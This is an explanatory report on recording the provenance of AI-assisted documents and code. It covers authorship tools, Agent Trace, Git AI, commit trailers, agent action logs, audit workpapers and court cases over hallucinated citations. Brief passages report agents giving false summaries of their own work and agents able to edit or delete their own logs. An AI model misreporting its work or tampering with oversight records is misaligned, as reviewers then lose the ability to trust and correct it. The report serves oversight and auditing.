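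Such a record can show how a claim entered a document. One passage states that Reactant's approach agrees with earlier findings about "faster editing", and Xiao traces those words back through four requests. The first was for a paragraph on the tool's advantages, the second was to cite an earlier system as an example, and the third was to replace that citation with one to the system's original paper. The claim about speed appeared only after the fourth, which was about how the approach agreed with earlier findings. A co-author who had checked the citation after the third request would have to check it again, because it now supports a different claim.

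Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for more than four months, and each reported at least 100 recorded requests over at least three projects. One was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, and traced it to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed another file. Another often switched agents because of usage limits and valued keeping a single history. The third had an agent look through old requests for repeated instructions and turn them into a reusable writing style.

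These accounts show that experienced academics can work with the tool for months and find some use for the records. Xiao presents them as examples, not as an evaluation, and says that no formal study has compared Reactant with ordinary chat or editing tools. The three users were colleagues who gave their feedback mostly in informal conversations. Nobody tested how often the agents' correspondences described the edits correctly, which matters most to a sceptical reader. Reactant also keeps its history in a project folder that the author controls, so outsiders would still need a timestamp or other independent evidence that nobody had rebuilt it later.

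### Tools that infer where text came from

Reactant works on plain text files, but most reports are written in Word or Google Docs, often with a chatbot in another window. Tools for that setting have to infer where text came from by monitoring it as it enters the document.

According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, Grammarly Authorship records typing and deletions in Word and Google Docs and, if the writer allows it, checks the clipboard to see where pasted text came from. Its report marks typed, copied and unknown passages in different colours and includes a replay of the writing. Tracking is off by default in both programs. In Google Docs, the software cannot identify the source of text copied from a desktop program or a private browser window. It also stores its data on one device, so if a writer continues a document on a second computer, the software there labels the earlier writing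 "Unknown".

Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a test of Grammarly Authorship. For an article that the site's writer had written, Authorship reported 95% human work, 2% copied from a news story and 3% unknown. The unknown part was the opening sentence, which the writer had brought in from another editor. Authorship correctly identified ChatGPT text pasted straight from the browser, but it reported an essay that Google's AI generated inside the document as 100% unknown. After Grammarly's "Humanize" feature reworded that essay, the report showed "75% Typed by a Human" and mentioned Grammarly's AI only in the small print.

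Grammarly has since corrected the label for reworded text, which now falls under "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI", according to Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025). In December 2025, Authorship still labeled text generated inside Google Docs as unknown. The University of Florida (2025) tried Authorship in writing courses and reported that students felt ownership of their work. That finding is useful to teachers but does not show how often the labels are right.

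HaLLMark, an earlier research tool described in *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023), puts the chatbot and the text editor in the same window. It highlights any AI text that a writer pastes from the chat panel and links it to the prompt. If the writer rewrites part of that text, the software attributes that part to the writer. Writers can also label a passage "AI-influenced" or remove a label. The researchers tried to detect AI influence automatically, but found the methods too unreliable.

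Thirteen creative writers each wrote two stories, one with HaLLMark and one with an ordinary chat interface, spending 20 minutes on each. AI-written text made up 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others, though the writers sent about as many prompts with each tool. They were more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark stories under their own names, rating their comfort 4.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.39 for the other stories. The ratings are imprecise because there were so few writers, and the confidence intervals overlap.

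The lower percentage partly reflects how HaLLMark counts, because rewriting a highlighted passage removes the highlight. One writer said that watching the highlighted text and its share of the total "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". In rewriting a passage, the writer may have thought harder about it, but the idea may still be the AI's. Zindulka's participants misremembered the source of an idea most often in this kind of mixed work. A record that keeps the AI's original wording beside the rewrite would show readers both contributions.

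*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) does keep that wording, and it shows readers how the text developed with marks that resemble traces on paper. Masking tape marks passages that an AI wrote, smudges mark passages it reworded, and traces of glue show where the writer discarded the AI's suggestions. Clicking on eraser crumbs reveals the prompt. The software saves a new version when AI text enters the document, when someone removes it completely, or when someone deletes at least ten characters from it. If Ben cut "roughly" from C2, the change would be too small to create a version, but a comparison with the AI's stored original could still reveal it.

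In a test of DraftMarks, 70 people saw an essay written with ChatGPT. Half saw it with DraftMarks, and half saw it with the AI sentences highlighted beside the chat log. On seven comprehension questions, the DraftMarks group averaged 4.29 correct answers and the other group 2.86. The group with the chat log was nearly as confident in its assessment of the essay, at 5.27 out of 7 against 5.81. So a full transcript may make readers feel informed without telling them much about how a text was written. In an earlier study of 21 readers, teachers valued this kind of detail, but academic reviewers mostly regarded it as extra work.

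The comprehension test showed that readers could understand the marks, but not that the marks were accurate. DraftMarks labels text as human if it can match it to keystrokes and labels everything else as AI-generated, including text pasted from another program. If Ana pasted the wording of section 14 from the legislature's website, DraftMarks would label the statute as AI-generated. It would label a chatbot's answer as human if she read it on her phone and typed it in.

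The four tools differ most in how they treat text that arrives from outside:

| Tool | Text pasted from outside | AI text that the writer retypes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactant | Unbound change | Unbound change |
| Grammarly Authorship | Website's name if known, otherwise unknown | "Typed by a human", at least in the beta version |
| HaLLMark | Writer's own text unless the writer labels it | Writer's own text unless the writer labels it |
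| DraftMarks | AI-generated | Human |

The Authorship entry for retyped text comes from an early FAQ, in which Grammarly said it planned to build models to tell composing from copying. Writing platforms such as Humanly also log keystrokes and have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

### Marking the gaps

An *unrecorded change* is a difference between two versions of a document that no entry in the record explains. Such changes are common even when the writer wants a complete record. Ana might forget to switch on tracking, or a colleague without the software might edit the file. In Xiao's introduction, 23 of the 61 steps after the first version were unrecorded changes, even though Xiao had built the tool. Each could be anything from a single comma to several pasted paragraphs, so the count does not measure how much of the text came from unrecorded changes.

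Software can detect an unrecorded change without knowing who made it. Suppose Ben made his March 13 edit to C2 on his home computer, where the firm's software did not run. When the file came back, the software could compare it with the last recorded version and store an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Last recorded version | March 12, 4:40 p.m., with its hash |
| Next version seen | March 13, 9:15 a.m., with its hash |
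| Difference | In C2, "would" became "could" |
| Origin | Not recorded |
| Later explanation | "I made this change at home." Typed by Ben, March 16 |

Ben's explanation goes in a separate field with its own date, because it is his recollection and not something the software detected. If he never gives one, the entry is still accurate.

The comparison cannot detect AI text that Ana retypes while the firm's software is running, because the record shows her typing with no gap. Only Ana could add that the text came from AI, and she would have to do it before she forgot.

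The Authorship test shows why filling gaps with a default label, as some developers do, will produce errors. The software labelled both the writer's own opening sentence and the Google essay "unknown". Counting unexplained text as human would have labelled the essay human-written, while counting it as AI would have labelled the writer's sentence AI-generated. More information, such as a log from Google, could distinguish the two cases.

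A wrong default also casts doubt on the other entries. If the city's lawyer finds one passage that the software labelled "Ana" on a guess, the lawyer can reasonably ask which other labels are guesses. Leaving the label blank avoids that problem, and somebody can still fill it in if the missing evidence turns up. Software may offer an estimate, as Authorship does when it runs an AI detector on unknown text, but it should label the estimate as one. In the test, the detector found AI patterns in most of the Google essay but none in some passages.

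The difficulty with open gaps is how readers react to them. Plagiarism Today first advised treating all unknown text as suspicious, but a month later argued that such text proves nothing either way. The later advice is fairer to a writer who has merely changed computers, but if gaps had no consequences, someone could hide an AI's work by turning the recorder off. How much a gap should matter depends on what the reader needs to know. A teacher who allows no AI help has no record to rely on for that passage and may need to talk to the student. A council member who wants to know whether section 14 requires a hearing can check the section itself, regardless of who typed the sentence.

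## Recording what AI agents wrote in code and did in a task

For decades, programmers have recorded who changed each line of code. Most use *git*, a program that stores a project's history as *commits*, which are saved versions with an author, a date and a message. The command `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file, and that commit's author. Git could supply the origin entry for the script behind C2, but it often names the wrong author.

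Suppose the assistant writes the script, a 40-line file called `cost.py`, and commits it. Git takes the author's name from the settings on Ana's computer, where the command runs, so `git blame` shows "Ana" beside all 40 lines. Before agents, the person listed as author had nearly always typed the code, or at least pasted it in.

Git records can greatly understate how much of a project agents wrote. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a computer-checked mathematical proof whose 126,367 lines were all written by agents. Yet 2,314 of the project's 2,778 commits are under human accounts, and only 788 (28.4%) carry any mark of an agent. Early in the project, agents ran on the researchers' own computers and used their git credentials, and the team only later gave the agents their own accounts and marks.

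Nobody knows what share of open-source commits are made with AI agents. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,226 repositories for the marks that five agents leave and found them on about 6% of commits between June 2025 and August 2026. That figure is a minimum, and it leaves out OpenAI's Codex entirely because the study's rules could not identify its commits.

### Agent Trace

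In January 2026 the company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, published a draft format for recording which lines an AI wrote. The basic unit of Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is the *trace record*. One for `cost.py` might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7c1e0f52-3b7a-4d0e-9a55-2f6c8d1b4e90",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-10T14:03:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
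    "revision": "3f7a2b1c9d0e4f5a6b7c8d9e0f1a2b3c4d5e6f70"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "cost.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-m-3.2" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 1, "end_line": 40 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `vcs` field identifies the commit. For each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed to it and, under each conversation, the line ranges it produced, so a conversation that wrote thirty scattered passages needs to name its model only once. A conversation can also link to the full exchange, which would let a reader trace line 12 back to the request behind it. The commit, the model and the link are all optional.

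A contributor is labeled `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. Software can use `unknown` to mark a gap instead of guessing. `mixed` is less helpful because it covers both AI output that a person edited and a person's code that an AI edited.

Cursor's non-goals for the format include tracking legal ownership or copyright, tracing which training data influenced the output, and judging whether the code is good. These exclusions keep the format small but leave it with only an origin entry. It has no dedicated fields for Ben's rerun of the script or Ana's sign-off. A firm could record them in the open-ended `metadata` field, which has the same drawback as custom fields in PROV and C2PA.

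The format is still an early draft. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as 0.1, but its examples use 0.1.0. It also does not specify where to store the records or what to do when programmers rewrite a project's history. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put the format in its "Assess" category in April and mentioned early support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode.

### Where line ranges go wrong

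Line numbers in a trace apply only to the commit that the trace names. To find out who wrote a line, software runs `git blame` to get the commit that last changed it and its line number in that commit, then looks up that commit's trace. If Ben inserts five lines after line 9 and commits them, the assistant's line 12 becomes line 17, but `git blame` still identifies it as line 12 of the earlier commit.

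Blame can't correct a line range that was already wrong when the commit was made. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026) describes a hands-on test with Claude Code and Jujutsu, an alternative to git, in which a small program added a trace record to a file after every edit. Claude Code wrote lines 1 to 6 of one file, a person added a function at the end, and the recorded range stayed correct. If the person had put the function in the middle, the range would have covered some of the person's lines and missed some of the agent's, because nothing updates a record after the program writes it. Blame couldn't tell the two sets of lines apart, since both belong to the same commit.

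Agent Trace allows an optional hash of the range's text, which software could use to find that text after it moves. Cursor's sample implementation did not write the hash when Classmethod tested the format. The hash would also stop matching if someone changed even one character in the range.

The test revealed two less obvious faults. Claude Code did not pass the model's name to the recording program, so a simple version of the program wrote the same name into every record. Cursor's sample implementation records the latest git commit when an agent edits a file, but the agent's changes have not been committed at that point, so the record identifies the commit before the agent's work.

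### Git AI and rewritten history

Git AI, an open-source extension to git, avoids these faults by working out the line numbers when the programmer commits. According to Git AI's account of its 1.0 release, it works as follows:

1. Just before an agent edits a file, Git AI takes a snapshot and attributes any change since the previous snapshot to a person.
2. Just after the edit, it takes another snapshot and attributes the difference to the agent.
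3. When someone commits, it combines the snapshots into an *authorship log*, which lists the line ranges that each agent session wrote in each file.
4. It attaches the log to the commit as a *git note*, a text that git stores beside a commit without altering it.

The note is stored outside the commit, which keeps the project's history tidy. But someone can change the note later without changing the commit's hash, so a sceptical reader would still want a timestamp on it.

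Programmers often rewrite their commit history before they share it. A *rebase* replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and a *squash* merges several commits into one. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents and its predecessor, so both operations create new commits with new identifiers, and the notes stay attached to the old ones. After a rebase, Git AI takes the attributions from the original branch and goes through the new commits in order, matching the text of each change to lines whose author is known. After a squash, it merges the old logs. Version 1.0 could also track code that a programmer copied to another part of the project, but Git AI later dropped copy detection from one of its comparisons because the detection left some lines with no data.

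That reversal comes from Git AI's *Changelog*, which is unusually frank about how line-level attribution fails. The Copilot command-line program and the Codex desktop app renamed their editing tools, and Cursor added a new one. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. Some squashes, rebases and contributions from forks lost their notes or gained wrong ones. In projects with about a thousand commits an hour, uploads of notes collided and some notes disappeared.

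Git AI's 1.0 design counts any edit that no agent reports as a person's. If an agent changed a tool's name, its code could therefore be recorded as human, the same error that a default label causes in documents. For a time, Git AI also attributed agent-written lines between two AI edits to people. The project has fixed the bugs it lists, but its changelog doesn't include an error rate. According to its site, Git AI is now part of OpenAI, whose Codex is among the agents Git AI tracks.

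### Commit trailers

A lighter method is the *trailer*, a line at the end of a commit message such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. It needs no extra software, and the commit's hash covers it. But a trailer applies to the whole commit, so if Ben's five lines and the assistant's 40 are in the same commit, it doesn't show who wrote which. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that some agents add themselves as co-authors, a few appear as the main author, others add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", and some leave no mark.

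Whether a commit credits an AI tool depends largely on settings. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text and Cursor lets them switch theirs off. Microsoft changed the default for its editor Visual Studio Code in three consecutive releases. One change made the editor name Copilot as a co-author by default, and a bug then credited Copilot with code it had not written, according to Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*. Microsoft reversed the default after complaints. Attested Delivery also objects to the "co-authored by" field itself, because it implies a person who shares credit, when the use of a tool is a fact about the process.

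A trailer can be missing or false, and software cannot reliably identify an agent's commits without it. Horikawa and colleagues removed the marks from agents' commits and trained detectors to recognise them. At the rate at which agent commits occur in practice, at most 33.2% of the commits that the best detector flagged were known to be an agent's. Some of the flagged commits counted as mistakes may have been an agent's too, because the researchers treated every commit without a recognised mark as human. Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the message, not from the code. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10, so a person who writes long messages would look like an agent.

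In one reported dispute, a contributor submitted a change to an open-source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only to complete lines while typing, and no commit carried a mark that could settle the matter.

When a project keeps both trailers and recordings of agent sessions, each can be used to check the other. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied student projects that were required to keep both, and estimated how complete the recordings were by counting how many of the agents' commits fell within two hours of a recorded session. An agent's commit with no session near it suggests that a recording is missing.

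*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, an early IETF draft, aims to make attribution in trailers survive rebases and squashes. It puts a signature in the trailer that covers the commit's *tree hash*, which depends only on the files' contents. This should work when the files end up identical, but a rebase onto a version in which other files have changed produces a different tree hash.

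### The Linux kernel's tag

The Linux kernel project tried a mandatory commit trailer and gave it up within a year. The original rule, in the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, asked contributors for an `Assisted-by` tag with the agent's name and the model's version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for the rule on the developers' mailing list in July. Developers could find the commits made with a particular model if a court ruled against it over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to some kind of security flaw.

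It was unclear what counted as assistance. In a message, Sasha Levin (2026) quotes a case from another developer, Theodore Ts'o, who had fixed a problem that an AI reviewer found. The code contained no AI output, but the commit message did, because it quoted the reviewer's concerns.

Many contributors ignored the rule. In a July test version of the kernel, 706 commits carried the tag, about 5% of the total. Corbet did not know how many should have carried it, but called the disregard "widespread" and thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Christian Brauner (2026) complained that the tags gave AI companies free advertising, and had the format cut to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Because the shorter tag did not identify the model, it could no longer serve either of the purposes Corbet had recalled. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) suggested adding what the model had done, as in `LLM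 [design, codegen, tests]`, which would have given reviewers some information.

By mid-October the developers had agreed to remove the AI tag requirement, according to Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but this information should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to a passage from the news site LWN in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). It will then be in the mailing list's archive and not in the commit that a later reader would find with `git blame`.

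The Linux kernel's current rule still forbids AI agents to add `Signed-off-by`, the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. A person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The project has in effect kept the sign-off but stopped requiring the entry that records the code's origin. This makes sense if the main need is for someone to answer for the code, but the project loses the ability to find a particular model's work later.

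### Logging what an agent did

Most of what went into Ana's report was never written as code, so a reader needs a log of the assistant's actions to reconstruct how it produced C1 or C3. A language model only produces text. To read a table, it outputs a request in a fixed format, and the program that runs the model, often called the *harness*, opens the file and returns the contents as more text. Every search, file and command passes through the harness, which can record each one as it happens.

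Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format for such logs. It covers details of the session, the messages, the calls to tools, the model's written reasoning and events in the system, all under a signature so that a transparency log can accept the record. For Ana's report, the useful entries would be these:

| Entry | What it should contain | Question it could answer |
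|---|---|---|
| Session | Versions of the model and the harness, settings, start and end | Does the log cover the whole session? |
| Request | Ana's exact words and any files she attached | Did anyone ask for weekdays only? |
| File or page read | Location, hash, and the part that reached the model | Could C1 have come from cell F14? |
| Command | The exact command, hashes of the script and its inputs, output and errors | Did this script produce $3.8 million? |
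| Edit | The text before and after | Did proofreading change C2? |
| Helper agent | Its own log and a link to the session that started it | Did another agent supply section 14? |

The detail in the third row matters because a harness may pass only part of a long file to the model. If the model received only the first ten rows of the agency's table, it cannot have read row 14, even though the log shows that it opened the file.

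Helper agents are harder to track because several can work at once. Git AI used to store each session as one flat list, which hid which agent had done what. It now stores sessions as trees and links each line of code to the tool call that produced it.

Since no entry shows the assistant opening the Transit Act, the citation in C3 probably came from the model's training or was made up. That inference depends on the log being complete, and logs from long projects often have gaps. Lu and colleagues assembled their log from several harnesses. Of its roughly 30 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 6.49 billion had no date, and about 2% had no model name.

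An agent's summary of its work cannot replace the harness's log. The same model writes the summary, and agents' accounts of what they or their programs did can be false, as Sánchez found with Claude Fable 5. Only the log can show whether the agent opened a page that its summary mentions.

The same caution applies to the model's written reasoning and to an agent's recorded replies. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes trailers for the tool, the model, the task, each prompt and each response. The prompts are good evidence of what the person asked for. A response, such as one about adding space below a title, is the agent's description of its edit, so a reader should compare it with the edit itself. In Lu and colleagues' project, an agent ended a long session by submitting a summary of the checks it had run, but separate software rebuilt the code before anyone could merge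 it.

Even the harness's log needs protection from the agent. In Classmethod's test, the traces went into a file in the project folder, and Git AI keeps its snapshots in a folder inside git's directory. An agent with permission to run commands there could usually edit or delete either, accidentally or deliberately. The harness should send entries, or at least their hashes, somewhere the agent cannot write.

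### What a reviewer gains

A line-level record is most obviously useful for finding the request behind a puzzling line. Suppose line 12 of `cost.py` multiplies the daily cost by 250, roughly the number of working days in a year. Ben could follow the trace to the conversation and see that Ana asked for the cost "a year" and the assistant chose working days by itself. Without the trace, he might assume that Ana chose them. Git AI's `/ask` command lets an agent answer questions about code from the original transcript. In the company's example, an agent with the transcript could give the reason for a design, whereas one with only the code could describe what the code did.

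Classmethod suggests that reviewers read the AI's lines carefully and skim the human ones. This is risky with present tools, because if Git AI misses an agent's edits and counts them as a person's, the reviewer will skim the lines that most need reading. The advice also doesn't help where agents write everything, as in Lu and colleagues' proof, because every line has the same label. Lines in such a project differ instead in the request, model and sources behind them.

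There is little evidence that any of this improves review. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged contributions from Claude Code needed further changes, including bug fixes. Reviewers therefore have plenty to catch, but the study does not show that labels would help them. Git AI offers companies dashboards that track how much AI code survives review and whether it causes incidents. The dashboards compare agents with one another, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of reviewers who have line-level records with reviewers who lack them. Researchers could do this fairly easily by planting known defects in a set of changes, giving the records to half the reviewers, and measuring how many defects each group finds and how long it takes.

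## Recording who checked a claim, and how

An agent's log can show that the assistant opened a table or ran a script, but not that a human reviewer read the result carefully, because a reviewer can approve a report without doing anything that leaves a trace. The value of a check entry therefore depends largely on whether someone who distrusts the reviewer could repeat the check.

### Checks that a stranger can repeat

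Checks differ in what a stranger would need in order to repeat them:

- A machine performs a *re-runnable* check and gives the same answer every time. Examples are a test suite, a citation lookup, and a proof checker, which is a program that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof. The stranger needs the same program and inputs.
- A *reading* check compares a claim with a source. The stranger needs the source and the exact place in it.
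- A *judgement* rests on the word of the person who made it. The stranger can question the reason but cannot repeat the judgement.

On March 12 nobody had looked at the Transit Act. Suppose Ben opens it the next morning, before Ana sends the report. The check entries could then look like this:

| Claim | Check entry | How a stranger could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Ben, March 12. Compared "41.3 million" with cell F14 of the agency's table, copy of March 10. Match after rounding. | Read the cell in the saved copy. |
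| C2 | Ben, March 12. Ran the saved script on the saved route ranking and timetable. Same total. Did not review the script's assumptions. | Run the script again. |
| C3 | Ben, March 13. Read section 14 on the legislature's website and saved a copy. It requires a hearing before a permanent closure and is in force. | Read section 14. |
| C4 | Ana, March 12. Her own recommendation. Reason: frequent buses on busy routes help more passengers than a new route would. | Nobody can, but a reader can dispute the reason. |

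C2 has the most repeatable check of the four and is still wrong. If line 12 of the script multiplies the daily cost by 250 working days, every rerun will give $3.8 million, whoever runs it. Over 365 days, the cost is about $5.5 million, which is close to the $5.6 million the city ended up paying. Ben would have caught the error by comparing line 12 with the intended meaning in the record, "seven days a week". C2 therefore needs a reading check as well as a rerun, and the council can at least see from the words "Did not review the script's assumptions" that nobody did one.

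### What auditors write down

Financial auditors have some of the most developed rules for recording who checked what. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit US public companies, and its standard *AS 1215* sets out what those firms must put in their *workpapers*, the written record behind an audit opinion. The main test is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could tell from the workpapers what the team did and found, who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An amended version of the standard, effective December 15, 2026, contains the same test as the earlier text.

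Ben's original entry, "Reran the script, same total", would fail because an outsider could not tell which version of the script he ran or on which files. For the rerun, the fuller entry in the table would pass, and it would also show that he did no other checks.

Several other rules would carry over well to a provenance record:

- **Items tested.** An auditor who tests a sample must identify it, for example as every 40th invoice starting with number 452. In a long report, Ben would list the figures he compared.
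- **Contrary evidence.** The auditor must keep information that contradicts the final conclusion, and must document disagreements within the team. If Ben had found a newspaper that gave 39 million passengers, the record would include it even though he decided to trust the agency.
- **Judgement.** The more judgement the work requires, the more the auditor should write. Provenance records usually do the reverse, because software fills in the entries for figures and leaves recommendations such as C4 nearly blank.
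- **Late additions.** The team must assemble the final file within 14 days of the audit report's release. After that nobody may delete anything, but people may add to the file if they give their name, the date and the reason.

Under the last rule, Ben could add his June notes to the file, dated June, but they would not be enough to prove that he did the work. An auditor who discovers a gap must show with "persuasive other evidence" that the team performed the procedure, and a spoken explanation alone is not enough. A court is less strict, because Ben could testify from memory and a jury could believe him.

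A tick alone is not an adequate record of a check. Auditors initial each procedure on a list as they finish it, but the background discussion to PCAOB's *AS 1215* explains that workpapers should support the initials with proper documentation.

Auditors can still fake workpapers despite these rules. In April 2016 the board's staff issued an alert about auditors who improperly altered documentation in connection with inspections, according to *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the profession. An inspector who sees only the finished file may not be able to tell when it was completed, and a trusted timestamp on the file's hash would help.

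Magazine journalism has a simpler version of the same idea. The writer gives the fact-checker an *annotated copy* of the article, with the source noted beside each statement, such as a page in a report, a recording, or the phone number of someone who can confirm it. The checker goes back to those sources and marks each statement as confirmed, corrected or still open. This is close to the table for Ana's report, except that readers normally don't see the annotated copy.

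### What a citation lookup misses

Lawyers have had to work out quickly how to check claims like C3, because language models are notorious for inventing citations. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers a free lookup that takes a reader from a citation to the case. Its version for programmers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) lists four kinds of mistake and what catches each. C3 could suffer from any of them:

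| Mistake | What catches it | How C3 might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist. | A lookup | The Act has no section 14. |
| The source exists but does not support the claim. | A careful reading | Section 14 is about fare increases. |
| The source is out of date. | A *citator*, a service that tracks which rulings later courts have overturned | The legislature repealed section 14 last year. |
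| The argument is weak. | Someone who knows the case | Section 14 is real, but nobody proposes to close a route. |

A lookup can be repeated and takes little effort, so there is little excuse for skipping it. In *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*, Berman compares two appeals-court rulings from spring 2026. The federal Seventh Circuit reminded lawyers that checking citations is "easier now than ever", since they can submit whole briefs to the research services Westlaw and LexisNexis. The Oregon Court of Appeals wrote that generating a brief with AI and then only cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". The two rulings are compatible, because a lookup catches only the first mistake in the table. A case cited for something it does not hold will pass, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out,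 and a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

Asking a legal AI tool whether a case supports a point does not count as looking up the case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases. Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

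The count has been falling. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by November 23. That pace would give about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

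The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2026 counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for the latest quarters may also grow.

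Some errors may also have changed into a form that courts notice less often. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem now often appears as "false quotes or statements of law". An opponent who looks up an invented case will fail to find it, but has to read a real case to discover that it was misdescribed. Some judges do this reading themselves. In January the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight citations in one motion that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or contained inaccurate quotations.

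### *Leiske v. Kidd*

A corrected document can still contain false claims, as happened in a Delaware case. In January 2026 the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief in the state's Court of Chancery. Five days later the defendants pointed out invented citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

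One citation was to a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, but the corrected brief still relied on it for the principle that the people who run a company almost always have a financial stake in its success. The decision is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. Checking only that the case existed would have missed the error in both the original and the corrected brief. The lawyer insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, but only the first claim was true.

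On July 1, the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) ordered the lawyer to explain himself under oath. Her questions amounted to a request for a provenance record, six months after the fact. She asked for a timeline of the tool's use, who had entered the prompts, and how the output got into the brief. She also asked what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used, whether any lawyer had verified the cited text, and whether the checkers' edits had reached the final version. Finally, she asked why the quotation marks were removed but the flawed statements remained, and whether the lawyer had personally read the decisions before filing the correction.

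*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. He had given the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In a ruling that Brinsa dates to November 13, the judge ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize his firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

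### The empty sign-off

An *empty sign-off* is a signature given without a check. The Delaware lawyer's signature certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and Will held that the lawyer could not delegate that duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Some courts now also make lawyers certify that they have checked their AI-assisted work, but a careless lawyer can sign that certificate, too, without checking the work.

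People who sign for a long report nearly always depend on others. Ana signed C1 and C2 based on Ben's checks, which is reasonable outside a courtroom if the record shows it. Her sign-off could name the check entries she relied on, with the hash of the wording each one covers. Software could then warn her when a claim has no check entry or its wording has changed since the check. It would have warned her about C3 on March 12, and about C2 after Ben changed "would" to "could".

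Software cannot detect that Ben typed "match" without opening the table, though a log of the files he opened would make the lie riskier. People have a strong incentive to skip the work. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study of service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If no one ever reads the check entries, people will probably fill them in without checking.

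### How many errors reviewers catch

Honest reviewers can also miss errors through *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts could catch errors in the ratings that its panel of three AI agents gave to teaching videos. The researchers replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones, and the experts marked how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by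 four.

The experts often noticed a problem and did nothing about it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI's rating was a planted error, and in 17% of the cases where it was correct. A check entry should therefore record what happened to the claim as well as what the checker thought of it. The experts were rating the quality of teaching, which is a matter of judgement, and people might do better on a claim like C1, which they can check by looking at a cell.

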